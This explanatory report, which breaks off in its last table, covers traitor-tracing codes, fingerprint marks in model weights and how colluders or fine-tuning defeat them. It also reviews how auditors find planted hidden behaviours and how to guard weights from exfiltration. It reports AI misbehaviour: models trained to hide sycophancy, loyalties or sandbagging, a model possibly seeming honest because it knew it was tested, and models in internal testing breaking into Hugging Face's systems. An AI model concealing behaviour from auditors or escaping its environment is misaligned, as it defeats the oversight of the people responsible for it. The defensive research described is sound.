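Telling 20 recipients apart takes only five bits (zeros or ones), which allow 32 different codes. The trouble starts when recipients compare their copies. Suppose three people receive these codes:

| Recipient | Hidden code |
|---|---|
| Ana | 0 1 1 0 1 |
| Ben | 0 0 1 1 1 |
| Cara | 0 1 1 1 1 |

Ana and Ben can see that their copies differ in the second and fourth places. If they use Ana's version of the second and Ben's version of the fourth, the combined copy carries Cara's code, and Cara gets the blame. A thief who breaks into two recipients' computers could do the same without their help.

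Traitor tracing is the design of codes that still identify at least one colluder when several recipients collude. Designers usually assume that colluders can't change the code where their copies agree, because they can't find it there.

### Tardos's code

In 2003 the mathematician Gábor Tardos published a code whose length is, up to a constant factor, the shortest possible. For each position, the owner picks a secret probability *p*, usually close to 0 or 1, and gives each recipient a 1 with that probability. If a copy leaks, the owner goes through the positions where it has a 1 and updates a suspicion score for every recipient:

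- If the recipient also has a 1, add √((1 − p)/p).
- If the recipient has a 0, subtract √(p/(1 − p)).

If *p* is 0.1, a matching 1 adds 3 points and a 0 subtracts a third of a point, because sharing a rare 1 with the leaked copy is strong evidence. An innocent recipient's score averages zero. The colluders can't all keep their scores that low, because wherever all of them have a 1, the leaked copy must have one too. The owner accuses everyone whose score passes a set threshold.

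The number of bits this takes is

m = 100 × c² × ⌈ln(1/ε)⌉

where c is the largest number of colluders the code has to withstand, ε is the probability of accusing a given innocent recipient, and the brackets mean rounding up. For three colluders and a false-accusation probability of 0.001, ln(1/ε) is 6.9, which rounds up to 7, so the code needs 100 × 9 × 7 = 6,300 bits. Doubling the number of colluders quadruples the length.

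The arithmetic is right, but Tardos's proof doesn't cover three colluders. In *Improved Versions of Tardos' Fingerprinting Scheme*, Blayer and Tassa explain that he proved the result for seven or more colluders and remarked that the proof could be extended to four. They reduced the constant from 100 to 85 and proved that the smaller constant works for two or more colluders, which gives 5,355 bits for the same example.

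The error probability also applies to each innocent person separately. With 100 innocent recipients, the chance of accusing at least one of them could be nearly 10%. To keep that chance at 0.1%, the owner has to set ε to 0.00001, which lengthens the code to 9,180 bits even with the smaller constant.

Such codes are too long for a film. Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues report in *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought* (2006) that a typical system can reliably read about seven bits per minute of video, so 6,300 bits would take 15 hours. They calculated that a code about a fifth as long would often be enough, but even that would take three hours of video. More encouragingly, Blayer and Tassa found in simulations that a constant below 8 was usually enough against groups of five to 20 colluders. Smaller groups needed a larger constant, and the simulations did not include groups of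 three.

### Marks in model weights

A large model has billions of weights, enough to hold a long code. It is harder to make the code survive changes to the model. Someone who obtains a model may fine-tune it, quantize it (store the weights less precisely) or merge it with another model, often for reasons unrelated to hiding its origin.

*Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes* (Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González, 2023) applies Tardos's idea to neural networks. A developer can hide a code in the weights, but then needs the leaked file to read it. Alternatively, the developer can train each copy to give unusual answers to secret prompts, and then test a suspicious online service by sending it those prompts.

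Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, marked a model by fine-tuning it to give chosen replies to secret prompts. The prompts were ordinary-looking English, and the replies were plausible but uncommon, with an average probability of 1.4% before training. The team put 24,576 such marks into the version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, without a significant loss on a standard set of tests. With an earlier method that also used English prompts, performance suffered after 256 marks.

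A developer needs many marks because fine-tuning erases some. After Nasery and colleagues fine-tuned marked models on other data, 77% of the marks survived when there were 1,024, and just over 60% when there were 8,192. Testing a service for a mark can also reveal that mark to the service's operator, so each mark may work only once.

Making the marks more durable reduces the model's performance. When Nasery and colleagues trained 1,024 marks into the model without trying to protect its other abilities, 97% survived fine-tuning, but the model scored 58.0 on the tests. With that protection, it scored 61.1, but only 77% of the marks survived.

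Other marks have also survived everyday changes fairly well. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that its marks in language models still worked after quantization and that most models kept them through fine-tuning on two datasets. *EverTracer* (2025) also tested merging and pruning (removing some of the weights) and found its marks robust, though in a limited range of scenarios. According to the survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), these are the field's standard tests, with fine-tuning historically the main one. They are weaker evidence of whether a mark would survive a skilled thief trying to remove it. *EverTracer* acknowledges that researchers had not yet systematically studied attacks designed to erase what such marks rely on.

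Recipients who collude are harder to identify than a single leaker. To catch them, Nasery and colleagues put each mark in a random 24% of the copies. With 2,048 marks in total, each copy carries about 500. If one copy leaks intact, it shows all 500 of its marks, while an innocent recipient's copy shares only about 120 of them. If three colluders compare copies and answer only when all three agree, they still reveal the roughly 29 marks their copies have in common, and an innocent recipient's copy would have about seven of those. In experiments, the researchers almost always identified one of three colluders once they used more than 2,048 marks. They did not test colluders who also fine-tune the model.

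*BlackCATT* (Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues, 2026) did test that combination, but on small image classifiers. In its tests, ordinary marks identified a single leaker well but failed when two recipients combined their copies, and the combined model worked about as well as before. The paper's improved marks, which use a Tardos code and training that anticipates collusion, identified at least one of two colluders in every trial. With five colluders, they always succeeded on one type of classifier but failed 54% of the time on another. When the colluders also pruned and fine-tuned the combined model, detection remained likely for groups of up to three or four.

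Image generators look more vulnerable. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) found that existing marks widely failed when people combined differently marked copies. It proposes copies that stop working properly when combined, which would prevent the leak instead of tracing it. Nobody appears to have shown that either approach works on a frontier language model.

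### Why auditors are awkward recipients for marked copies

Thorough auditors do many of the things that damage marks. They may need to fine-tune a model to see what it is capable of, and they may prune parts of it to learn what those parts do. Auditors also look for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a certain input triggers, and a mark based on secret prompts works the same way. An auditor who found such a mark might reasonably report it as a sign of tampering. The developer could explain the marks in advance, but that would help a dishonest auditor remove them.

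A mark may also leave room for dispute about who leaked the weights. *ZK-Trace* (2026) puts Tardos codes into the weights of smaller networks, but these don't show whether a copy leaked from the recipient or from the server that issued it, because both hold the same copy. Developers could reduce this problem by deleting each marked copy after delivery, though the auditor would have to trust them to do so. A mark also doesn't show whether an auditor published the weights or a hacker stole them from the auditor's computer.

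### What marks can't do about a leak

Marking copies doesn't let a developer take back a model once it has been published. Mistral's chief executive said the company's leaked model was watermarked, and it spread anyway. At best, identifying the leaker lets the developer deny that person access to the next model and perhaps discourages others from leaking. This was useful to film studios, which send out new films every year, but it is much less useful if the first leak gives the public a model that can help with a biological weapon.

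Tracing can't start until the owner finds a leaked copy, as Meerwald-Stadler points out in *Traitor Tracing in Content Distribution*. Nasery and colleagues' scheme likewise assumes that whoever has the model offers it to the public. A foreign intelligence service could run stolen weights on its own computers for years without giving the developer anything to test. A thief could also use the weights to train a new model and release only that. In *ZK-Trace*'s experiments, a model trained this way did not carry the mark hidden in the original's weights.

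Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues argue that marks deter because colluders can't work out how likely they are to be caught, and they note that researchers often consider a 50% chance of detection enough. Their argument is plausible for an employee who wants to show off a model online, but much less so for a spy who never intends to publish the weights and would have their own government's protection if the theft were discovered.

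## What access do auditors get now, and what would more access tell them?

Outside evaluators mostly test frontier models by asking them questions, and in the best-documented recent cases they had about a week. New rules and pledges call for more auditing but include little detail about what auditors may see. In experiments, access to a model's internals helped auditors with some models and distracted them with others. Hardly any audit task requires the auditor to hold a copy of the weights.

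### What evaluators see today

Charnock and colleagues reviewed the reports on outside testing that developers and evaluators had published by January 2026. Evaluators usually had black-box access, sometimes with the model's written reasoning, and worked for days rather than weeks. Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests or repeat ones that failed, so they rely on the tests they already have.

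Auditors also have to take the developer's word for things they can't see. After one evaluation, OpenAI assured METR that its findings did not contradict the company's internal results, which is less useful than seeing those results. Apollo worried that Claude Sonnet 4.5 might have seemed honest partly because it could tell it was being tested. Charnock and colleagues think the developer's full test records could help settle such questions.

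These examples date from 2025, so access to the latest models may be better. Outsiders can't easily check this, because developers grant deeper access through individual contracts whose terms are rarely public, as Brundage and colleagues point out. The developer can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what gets published. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance and place the best practice of early 2026 at the lowest. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out that the company was deceiving them about anything important.

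### What rules and pledges require

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the most specific about access. It calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations, about four times as long as Claude Sonnet 4.5's evaluators got. It also calls for "appropriate" access, which can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes". Charnock and colleagues match these terms to black-box, grey-box and white-box access. On that reading, a developer that only lets evaluators query its model can still comply.

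In the United States, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 directed agencies to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order calls for protection against leaks by insiders, but it doesn't specify whether the government's testers may only query the model or also inspect its weights. The White House then declined to publish the framework, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

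Government testers may also lack independence. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said that staff at CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI safety centre, were reporting informally to a White House office.

On 29 September 2026, leaders of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with Trump. Each company promised internal controls, an "independent external auditor" to assess whether they work, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). In December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year "to monitor model safety", according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors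 to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies' minimum standards for their controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline. The reported terms do not specify what the auditors may see.

State laws don't fill this gap. The laws in California, New York and Illinois focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law, SB 53, does not require developers to let auditors examine their models.

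Three proposals in Congress would create a regulator that could block dangerous models. The table follows the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| Proposal | Who would test models | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside AI companies | Tests before a company uses a model internally or releases it; models must meet government safety standards |
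| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | No release without government approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standards |

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Any of the three could greatly increase the number of people in government or at private auditors who examine unreleased models.

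### Why researchers expected deeper access to help

Casper, Kolt and colleagues made the best-known case for white-box audits in 2024. They argued that black-box methods had proved unreliable for finding backdoors and jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards). An auditor with gradients can search for a harmful prompt methodically instead of guessing. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training has only suppressed. This evidence covered individual techniques and did not show whether auditors with more access would reach better conclusions.

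Researchers have since tested that with auditing games, in which they plant a fault in a model and ask others to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two from 2025. In one, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers, and three of four human teams discovered this hidden objective. Those three teams had both the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only query the model, so the game can't show whether the weights or the data made the difference. In the other, by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

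### AuditBench

Human auditors are scarce, and they can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They taught each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess.

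The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. In each audit, it questioned a model and then made ten guesses about that model's hidden behaviour. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access it needs | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chat | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | Control of the raw text | 58.0% |
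| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | Control of the raw text | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with a helper model | Control of the raw text | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | Control of the raw text | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results of an earlier automated test | Chat | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Changing activations | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box, but they need more than an ordinary chat window. In text completion, the auditor sends text without the markers that separate user from assistant, and the model continues it. The output may then include information that the model has learned to leave out when responding as an assistant. Without a helper model that wrote many varied prompts, these tools did no better than chat. A developer could give auditors this control over the model's input without showing them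 any internals.

White-box tools had mixed results. They helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, where the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With models that had the stronger training against confessing, the agent did almost four percentage points worse with white-box tools than with chat alone. On the hardest models, which had the stronger training and had learned their behaviour from example conversations, no tool of either kind beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

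Some results differed greatly from the averages. One model was biased against AI regulation, and the agent discovered this in only one of 16 audits when it could only chat with the model. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into recognizable topics, pointed the agent towards AI governance, and it then found the bias in eight audits. With either of two black-box tools, it found the bias in 15. Another model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. No white-box tool helped the agent discover this, but when the agent had the model write the user's next message, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed up this clue and succeeded in 15 of 16 audits.

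Extra information sometimes made the audits worse. Steering a model towards honesty often made it report faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them. Agents that read summaries of an earlier automated test questioned the model only about a third as often, and half of them pursued ideas taken from the summaries. Human auditors who receive a developer's internal test reports might likewise concentrate on problems the developer already knows about. They could avoid this by doing some of their own testing first.

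These results don't settle how useful white-box access would be to the best auditors. Today's AI agents are far more capable than Claude Haiku 4.5 and may make better use of a model's internals. The planted behaviours also came from narrow retraining, which can leave unusually clear traces there, so faults that arise in ordinary training may be harder to find. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which might prefer auditors to need less access, but they published the models and the agent so others can check the results.

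### Other experiments

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) also found that white-box tools beat plain questioning but not the best alternatives. Each model held secret information, such as a word it must not say. When an auditor asked about the secret directly, a model could refuse without using it, so the model's activations did not always contain it. Even a perfect view of the internals shows only what the model is computing at that moment, so the auditor still has to find a question that makes the model use the secret.

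However, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that five black-box techniques never detected a planted loyalty unless the auditors knew whom the model served. This shows a need for better audit methods, but it doesn't show that white-box tools would have succeeded.

The case for deeper access is stronger when the auditor wants to know what a model can do. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments by Che and colleagues and by Hofstätter and colleagues in which attacks on a model's internals uncovered dangerous abilities or behaviour that questioning the model had not revealed. A thief with the weights could retrain the model, so an auditor needs to try retraining it too to judge how dangerous a theft would be.

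### What is a clean audit worth?

The AuditBench figures allow a rough estimate of how much an audit that finds nothing should reassure anyone. If one model in ten has a hidden behaviour of this kind, and an audit using chat alone would find it 35.5% of the time, a clean result lowers the probability that a model has one from 10% to 6.7%. A clean result with the best black-box tool lowers it to 4.5%. On the models where white-box tools helped most, a clean result with those tools would lower it to 5.6%, compared with 6.2% for chat alone.

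On the hardest models, where the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, a clean audit would still leave an 8% chance of a hidden behaviour. Real audits may be less reliable, because AuditBench counted an audit as a success if one of ten guesses was right. A real auditor would have to work out which of the ten was right.

More time might help as much as deeper access. Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter the output of some white-box tools over several rounds before it was useful to the agent, and they practised on 12 of the models first. An evaluator with five working days could hardly do the same for an unfamiliar model.

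### Which tasks need which access?

| What the auditor wants to know | What they need |
|---|---|
| Will the model help with dangerous tasks once its safeguards are off? | Outputs from a version without refusal training or filters |
| Does it hide a behaviour or loyalty? | Outputs, with control of the raw text; activations may help |
| How likely is a rare harmful answer? | The probabilities of output words |
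| Which prompts defeat its safeguards? | Outputs; gradients make the search more efficient |
| What could someone retrain it to do? | Fine-tuning |
| Do the company's internal controls work? | Documents, logs and interviews |

Access to a model's word probabilities can save auditors a lot of work. If a model gives a particular harmful answer once in 100,000 tries, an auditor would have to ask about 300,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing it. With the probability of each word, the auditor can calculate how likely that exact answer is from a single run, but would still have to guess its wording.

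Casper and colleagues pointed out that even gradient searches and fine-tuning can run on the developer's computers. The AuditBench researchers could use Llama's published weights, but their tools only needed to send text to the model and read or change its activations.

One better reason to want a copy is that an auditor could repeat a test years later, even if the developer withdraws the model or a government cuts off access, as happened with Anthropic's models in June 2026. A developer could meet most of this need by promising to keep the audited version available.

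The other reason for an auditor to hold a copy of the weights is distrust of the developer. A developer that runs the model itself could secretly show the auditor a safer one. Holding a copy prevents the developer from switching models halfway through the audit, but doesn't prove that the copy is the model customers use. To rule out that kind of deception, an auditor would need Brundage and colleagues' highest level of assurance, which nobody can yet provide.

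An auditor therefore rarely needs to hold a copy of a closed model. The auditors whom the six companies have promised to hire by 31 December will have even less reason to, because the accord asks them to assess internal controls, which mostly involves documents and logs.

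## How could auditors study weights without holding a copy?

Four arrangements let an auditor examine a model's internals without receiving a usable copy of the weights. The auditor can work in a secure room, on a locked-down terminal, through a remote interface that returns activations or gradients, or with a hardware enclave, which keeps the weights encrypted except inside the chip that uses them. Developers should often combine these arrangements, because each has weaknesses that another can address.

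### Secure rooms and locked-down terminals

Volkov and colleagues propose that auditors work in the kind of room that intelligence agencies use for secret documents. The auditor hands over their phone and bags at the door. The walls block sound and radio signals, staff regularly search for hidden devices, and armed guards control the entrance. Inside, the auditor can do whatever the audit requires, including retraining the model, but can't bring in a drive to copy the model.

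Other industries already use milder versions, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research centre GovAI, describes several. The European Central Bank's inspectors work in a lockable room at the bank under inspection, and can read its systems but not change them. In US patent cases, reviewers read the other side's source code on a secured computer at a law office, which logs every inspection and lets nobody remove a copy. So experts can do demanding work under these conditions, though the paper gives no count of leaks from either arrangement.

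The main drawbacks of such a room are upkeep and inconvenience. Volkov and colleagues don't estimate either, and they leave open whether working there would cut an auditor's productivity by 20% or by a factor of ten. They suggest sharing rooms that universities already have, or setting up temporary ones. Auditors could also do most of their work elsewhere and use the room only for tests that need the model's internals.

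Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, preferred on-site audits on security grounds but called them infeasible at the time. They expected governments to see foreign inspectors as potential spies, and no international body has the authority over AI that the IAEA has over nuclear material. These obstacles apply mainly to compulsory inspections across borders. Tlaie and Farrell recommended voluntary visits in the meantime, and several took place in 2026.

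A locked-down terminal is a cheaper alternative. It is a laptop with no working USB ports, printer connection or video output. Its software does little except check the user's identity and open an encrypted connection to the developer's research system. The auditor types commands and reads the results, while the model runs on the developer's servers. The developer can watch for unusual activity and lock the laptop remotely, but the auditor keeps their phone and can photograph the screen.

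### How long would it take to steal a trillion weights?

A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it over a connection that carries a billion bits a second takes 8,000 seconds.

| Speed | What it corresponds to | Time to copy 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | A fast office connection | 2.2 hours |
| 1 megabyte per second | A deliberately slowed connection | 12 days |
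| 10 bytes per second | A very fast typist | About 3,000 years |

Copying the weights by hand is therefore hopeless, but a camera is much faster than a typist. Suppose a program displays the weights as dense patterns, similar to QR codes, that hold 10 kilobytes each. A phone filming ten of these a second could record the whole model in about four months. That is slow and conspicuous but feasible, which is why secure rooms ban phones.

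An outbound transfer limit restricts how much data can leave the system that holds the weights. Tlaie and Farrell recommend slowing the connection so that a large theft is difficult and easier to notice. A speed limit is not enough for a long audit, though, because 1 megabyte a second adds up to about 31 terabytes in a year. Limiting the total transferred over the whole audit solves this problem. With a 10-gigabyte limit, an auditor could take at most 1% of the file, or 2% if each weight were stored in half a byte, which would somewhat reduce the model's quality.

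Limits on how much data can leave a server work better for auditors than for customers. If a developer sends its customers a billion answers a day at 2 kilobytes each, 2 terabytes leave its servers daily, and a thief could try to hide the weights in that traffic. A separate server for a few auditors needs to send out far less, so the developer can set a much lower limit there.

But a limit low enough to protect the weights may do little against distillation. Anthropic treats 10,000 transcripts as enough for a successful attack. At about 8,000 words each, they would take up half a gigabyte, well within the 10-gigabyte limit. A secret training method might fit on one page. To catch leaks this small, the developer also has to check the contents of what leaves, a step that UK Biobank's platform lacked.

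The limit also has to cover every route by which data can leave. Charnock, Williams and colleagues report that in 2026 several test environments that AI developers believed were isolated turned out not to be.

### Remote interfaces that show the model's internals

An auditor can do white-box work from their own office through a remote interface. They write a short program specifying which parts of the model they want to read or change, and send it to the developer's server. The server checks the request, runs the model with any changes, and returns only the values the auditor asked for. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research project, already gives researchers this kind of access to large models. It shows that the method is practical, but because most of those models have public weights, it doesn't test whether the method can keep weights secret.

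The volume of data is a problem even for honest auditors. If a model has 100 layers and each produces 10,000 activations for every word, at two bytes each, the activations take up 2 megabytes per word. A 1,000-word text would then produce 2 gigabytes, a fifth of the 10-gigabyte allowance.

Gradients vary more in size. A full set of gradients, one for each weight, is as large as the weights file, so a transfer limit would block it. But an auditor searching for a prompt that defeats the safeguards needs only the gradients for the input text, about 20 megabytes for 1,000 words. For larger jobs, the auditor's program can analyze the data on the developer's server and send back a summary, such as a list of the topics active in the model.

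An auditor could also try to work out the weights from the activations. Much of a language model consists of layers that multiply their input by a table of weights, so an auditor who sees enough of a layer's inputs and outputs can solve for the table. If the table has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, this takes at least 10,000 input-output pairs, and the outputs alone contain 100 million numbers, as many as the table itself. Rebuilding the weights therefore requires at least as much data as copying them, so the same transfer limit protects against both. The limit wouldn't stop someone from recovering one small layer, as researchers did with OpenAI's models, but one layer isn't enough to run a model.

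Charnock, Williams and colleagues point out that remote access often requires the developer to expose login details over the internet, where an attacker who breaks into the auditor's network can steal them. The attacker could then use the model, although the transfer limit would still protect most of the weights. Having auditors work in a room avoids this risk. Remote access also requires the developer to build the interface and update it as the model changes.

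### Hardware enclaves

A hardware enclave is a protected area of a chip that even the machine's administrators can't look into. The developer sends the weights encrypted, and they stay encrypted on the hard drive, so anyone who copies the drive can't read them. The chip then sends the developer a signed fingerprint of the software it has loaded. If this matches the fingerprint of the version the developer approved, the developer sends the key directly to the enclave, which decrypts the weights and runs the model.

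An enclave could let an auditor run the model on equipment that neither side fully controls. The developer wouldn't have to trust the auditor's staff with the weights, and the auditor could keep their test questions from the developer. KPMG's theft of inspection lists showed why such questions need to stay secret. An enclave could also help auditors detect whether a developer has shown them a safer model than the one customers use. If the chips that serve customers also produced a signed fingerprint of their weights, the auditor could compare it with the enclave's.

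An enclave's protection depends on the software approved to run in it. If that software has a command that exports the weights, the enclave will run it, so the enclave still needs a restricted interface and a transfer limit. Tlaie and Farrell also warn that highly skilled attackers may be able to infer secrets from a chip's power use or timing.

In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell considered enclaves the most promising way to protect a model during a remote audit, but thought it was unknown whether enclaves could handle models with billions of weights. That doubt looks out of date, because Nvidia now sells data-centre chips with an enclave mode, and its newer ones can protect a model spread across several chips. Doubts about whether enclaves can withstand determined attackers are harder to dismiss, because researchers with physical access to the machine have repeatedly broken them. The safest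 place for an enclave is therefore the developer's own building, where it adds a layer of protection but gives the auditor less independence. The main alternative, computing on data that stays encrypted, was still far from ready for modern language models when Tlaie and Farrell wrote.

### Which attackers could these measures stop?

RAND's 2024 report on protecting weights sorts attackers into five levels of ability and defines a matching security level for each. A developer at security level 3 should be able to stop most attackers from the first three levels. Tlaie and Farrell use the same attacker levels to rank threats to remote audits.

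| Level | Attackers | Example of a threat to a remote audit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbyists and untargeted attacks | Someone finds a login key that an auditor posted by accident |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | A fake email tricks an auditor into giving up a password |
| 3 | Criminal organizations and insiders | An auditor stores login details where outsiders can find them |
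| 4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence services and similar groups | Attackers exploit a known flaw that nobody has fixed |
| 5 | The best-funded state campaigns | A government uses an unknown flaw to steal the weights |

The scale measures attackers' resources, which can make insiders look less dangerous than they are. Tlaie and Farrell put sabotage by an angry contractor at level 1 because it takes hardly any resources. They therefore added a second scale for how much a threat depends on someone's intent, and the contractor's sabotage gets the top score on it.

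Developers don't publish independent ratings of their security on RAND's scale, so it is hard to tell their exact levels. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it began limiting outbound traffic from the systems that held its weights, but said the new standard did not cover the most sophisticated attackers. Leading developers admit they can't stop insiders who work with foreign intelligence services, which suggests they are below level 4. RAND judged in 2024 that level 5 would take years of work and probably help from governments.

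Most auditors are much smaller than the frontier developers they examine, and few could afford the same level of security. If a developer sends an auditor a copy of its weights, they are only as safe as the less secure of the two organizations, because a thief who can't get into the developer's network can try the auditor's.

### The RUSI taskforce's ratings

In May 2026, Hurel and colleagues published an access–risk matrix for RUSI that rates how much each kind of access would help with each kind of harm. "High" means the access is a primary means of attack, without which the attack would be much harder. It doesn't mean the attack is likely. The table shows some of the ratings.

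| What the auditor can do | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Getting around safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that continues after approval ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query it | Medium | – | High | Low | Medium |
| Read its internals | High | – | Medium | High | – |
| Change its internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that write access, which lets an auditor change the model's internals, is the riskiest kind overall. Someone with it could remove the safeguards or plant a backdoor. But in the matrix, they rate write access below read access for theft risk. A developer that mainly fears leaks should therefore worry more about read access.

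Tampering is also easier to contain than theft. The developer can keep a separate copy on its own servers for the auditor to retrain, then delete it after the audit. Any backdoor the auditor added would be deleted too, as long as the developer never deploys that copy.

The ratings come from three workshops and consultations involving 39 experts in all, not from counts of leaks. Hurel and colleagues call them "merely indicative" and recommend testing them against real incidents. Google supported the project, and staff from frontier AI companies took part. Developers have an interest in making outside access look dangerous, but the report argues for safeguards matched to each risk instead of blanket restrictions.

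The report makes developers responsible for the technical controls it recommends, and both developers and auditors responsible for most of the procedures and contracts. That division makes sense for hosted access, where the developer runs the equipment and the auditor decides who uses it.

### Auditors inside the company

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get access similar to an employee's and usually work in the developer's offices. They can test internal systems, interview staff and read internal documents. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that checking only the finished model misses dangers that arise earlier. In July 2026, OpenAI models still in internal testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, and no test of a finished model could have prevented that.

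METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic testing the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI, rather than the planned two, investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Their AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000 in computing. Even on site, they couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

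In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators permanently, and OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use company equipment in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture.

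OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

GovAI's paper proposes standards under which evaluators would be present continuously, have the same access as employees who do similar work, and publish detailed reports at least every three months. At a minimum, they would examine how the company monitors its AI agents, what it allows those agents to do, and whether its models have developed unwanted goals. Only the last is likely to require access to a model's internals. The paper also recommends that evaluators test the defences around the weights, which they could do without reading the weights.

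Employee-like access doesn't have to include permission to copy the weights. If the developer's own risk staff can't download them, the evaluators shouldn't be able to either. Know-how is harder to protect, because someone who spends months in an office overhears conversations and sees work unrelated to the audit. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend seating evaluators away from such work and making them wait before they join a competitor. An auditor who works in a secure room for a week learns less about the company. An embedded assessment may therefore protect the weights better than a remote one but expose more of the developer's methods.

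### Can an auditor be independent on the developer's premises?

The developer controls the building, the laptops and the logs, so it could learn the auditor's test questions. It could reduce that risk by monitoring only how much data auditors move and giving the detailed logs to a third party, which would open them only after a suspected leak. An enclave would offer more privacy, but most of an embedded evaluator's work involves people and documents, which an enclave can't help with.

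The developer can also influence what the public learns. Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings from its reports. Amodei has proposed limiting such cuts to material such as trade secrets and security details, with no right to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could remove almost anything that wasn't already public. GovAI's paper recommends that evaluators keep editorial control and state whether any cuts affect their conclusions. Readers would then know that something important was missing, though not what it was.

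Evaluators may also become less critical as they get to know the developer's staff, or to avoid offending a possible future employer. Anthropic says that evaluators should own no shares in the company they assess. The GovAI paper suggests rotating the people on site and having colleagues who work elsewhere review their findings. But each new evaluator has to learn the developer's systems and becomes one more person who knows its secrets.

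None of this helps if the company ignores what the evaluators find. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the assessments "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Apollo hopes to do such work, so it has an interest in generous terms, but the six days at OpenAI support its point about access.

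## How much risk would an auditor program add, and what reduces it most?

If a developer sent copies of a model's weights to 20 auditing organizations, the chance of a leak within a year might be about 17%. If 30 auditors worked on the developer's premises instead, it might be about 1%, and few of those leaks would include the weights. These illustrative figures combine leak rates from other fields with some guesses, and the true risks could easily be ten times higher or lower. The figures are more useful for comparing designs than for predicting leaks.

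### Three designs

In design A, each of 20 organizations holds a copy of the weights and lets ten of its staff use it. In design B, 30 named auditors work in the developer's offices on its equipment. In design C, 100 people at 20 organizations study the model through a remote white-box interface. Each program lasts a year. Leaks here include cases where unauthorized people get the weights, use of the model, or confidential details about it.

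| Yearly chance of a leak from | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.0004% (US clearance holders, if one offender in ten is caught) | 0.02% (PCAOB staff) | 0.1% (senior Federal Reserve examiners) |
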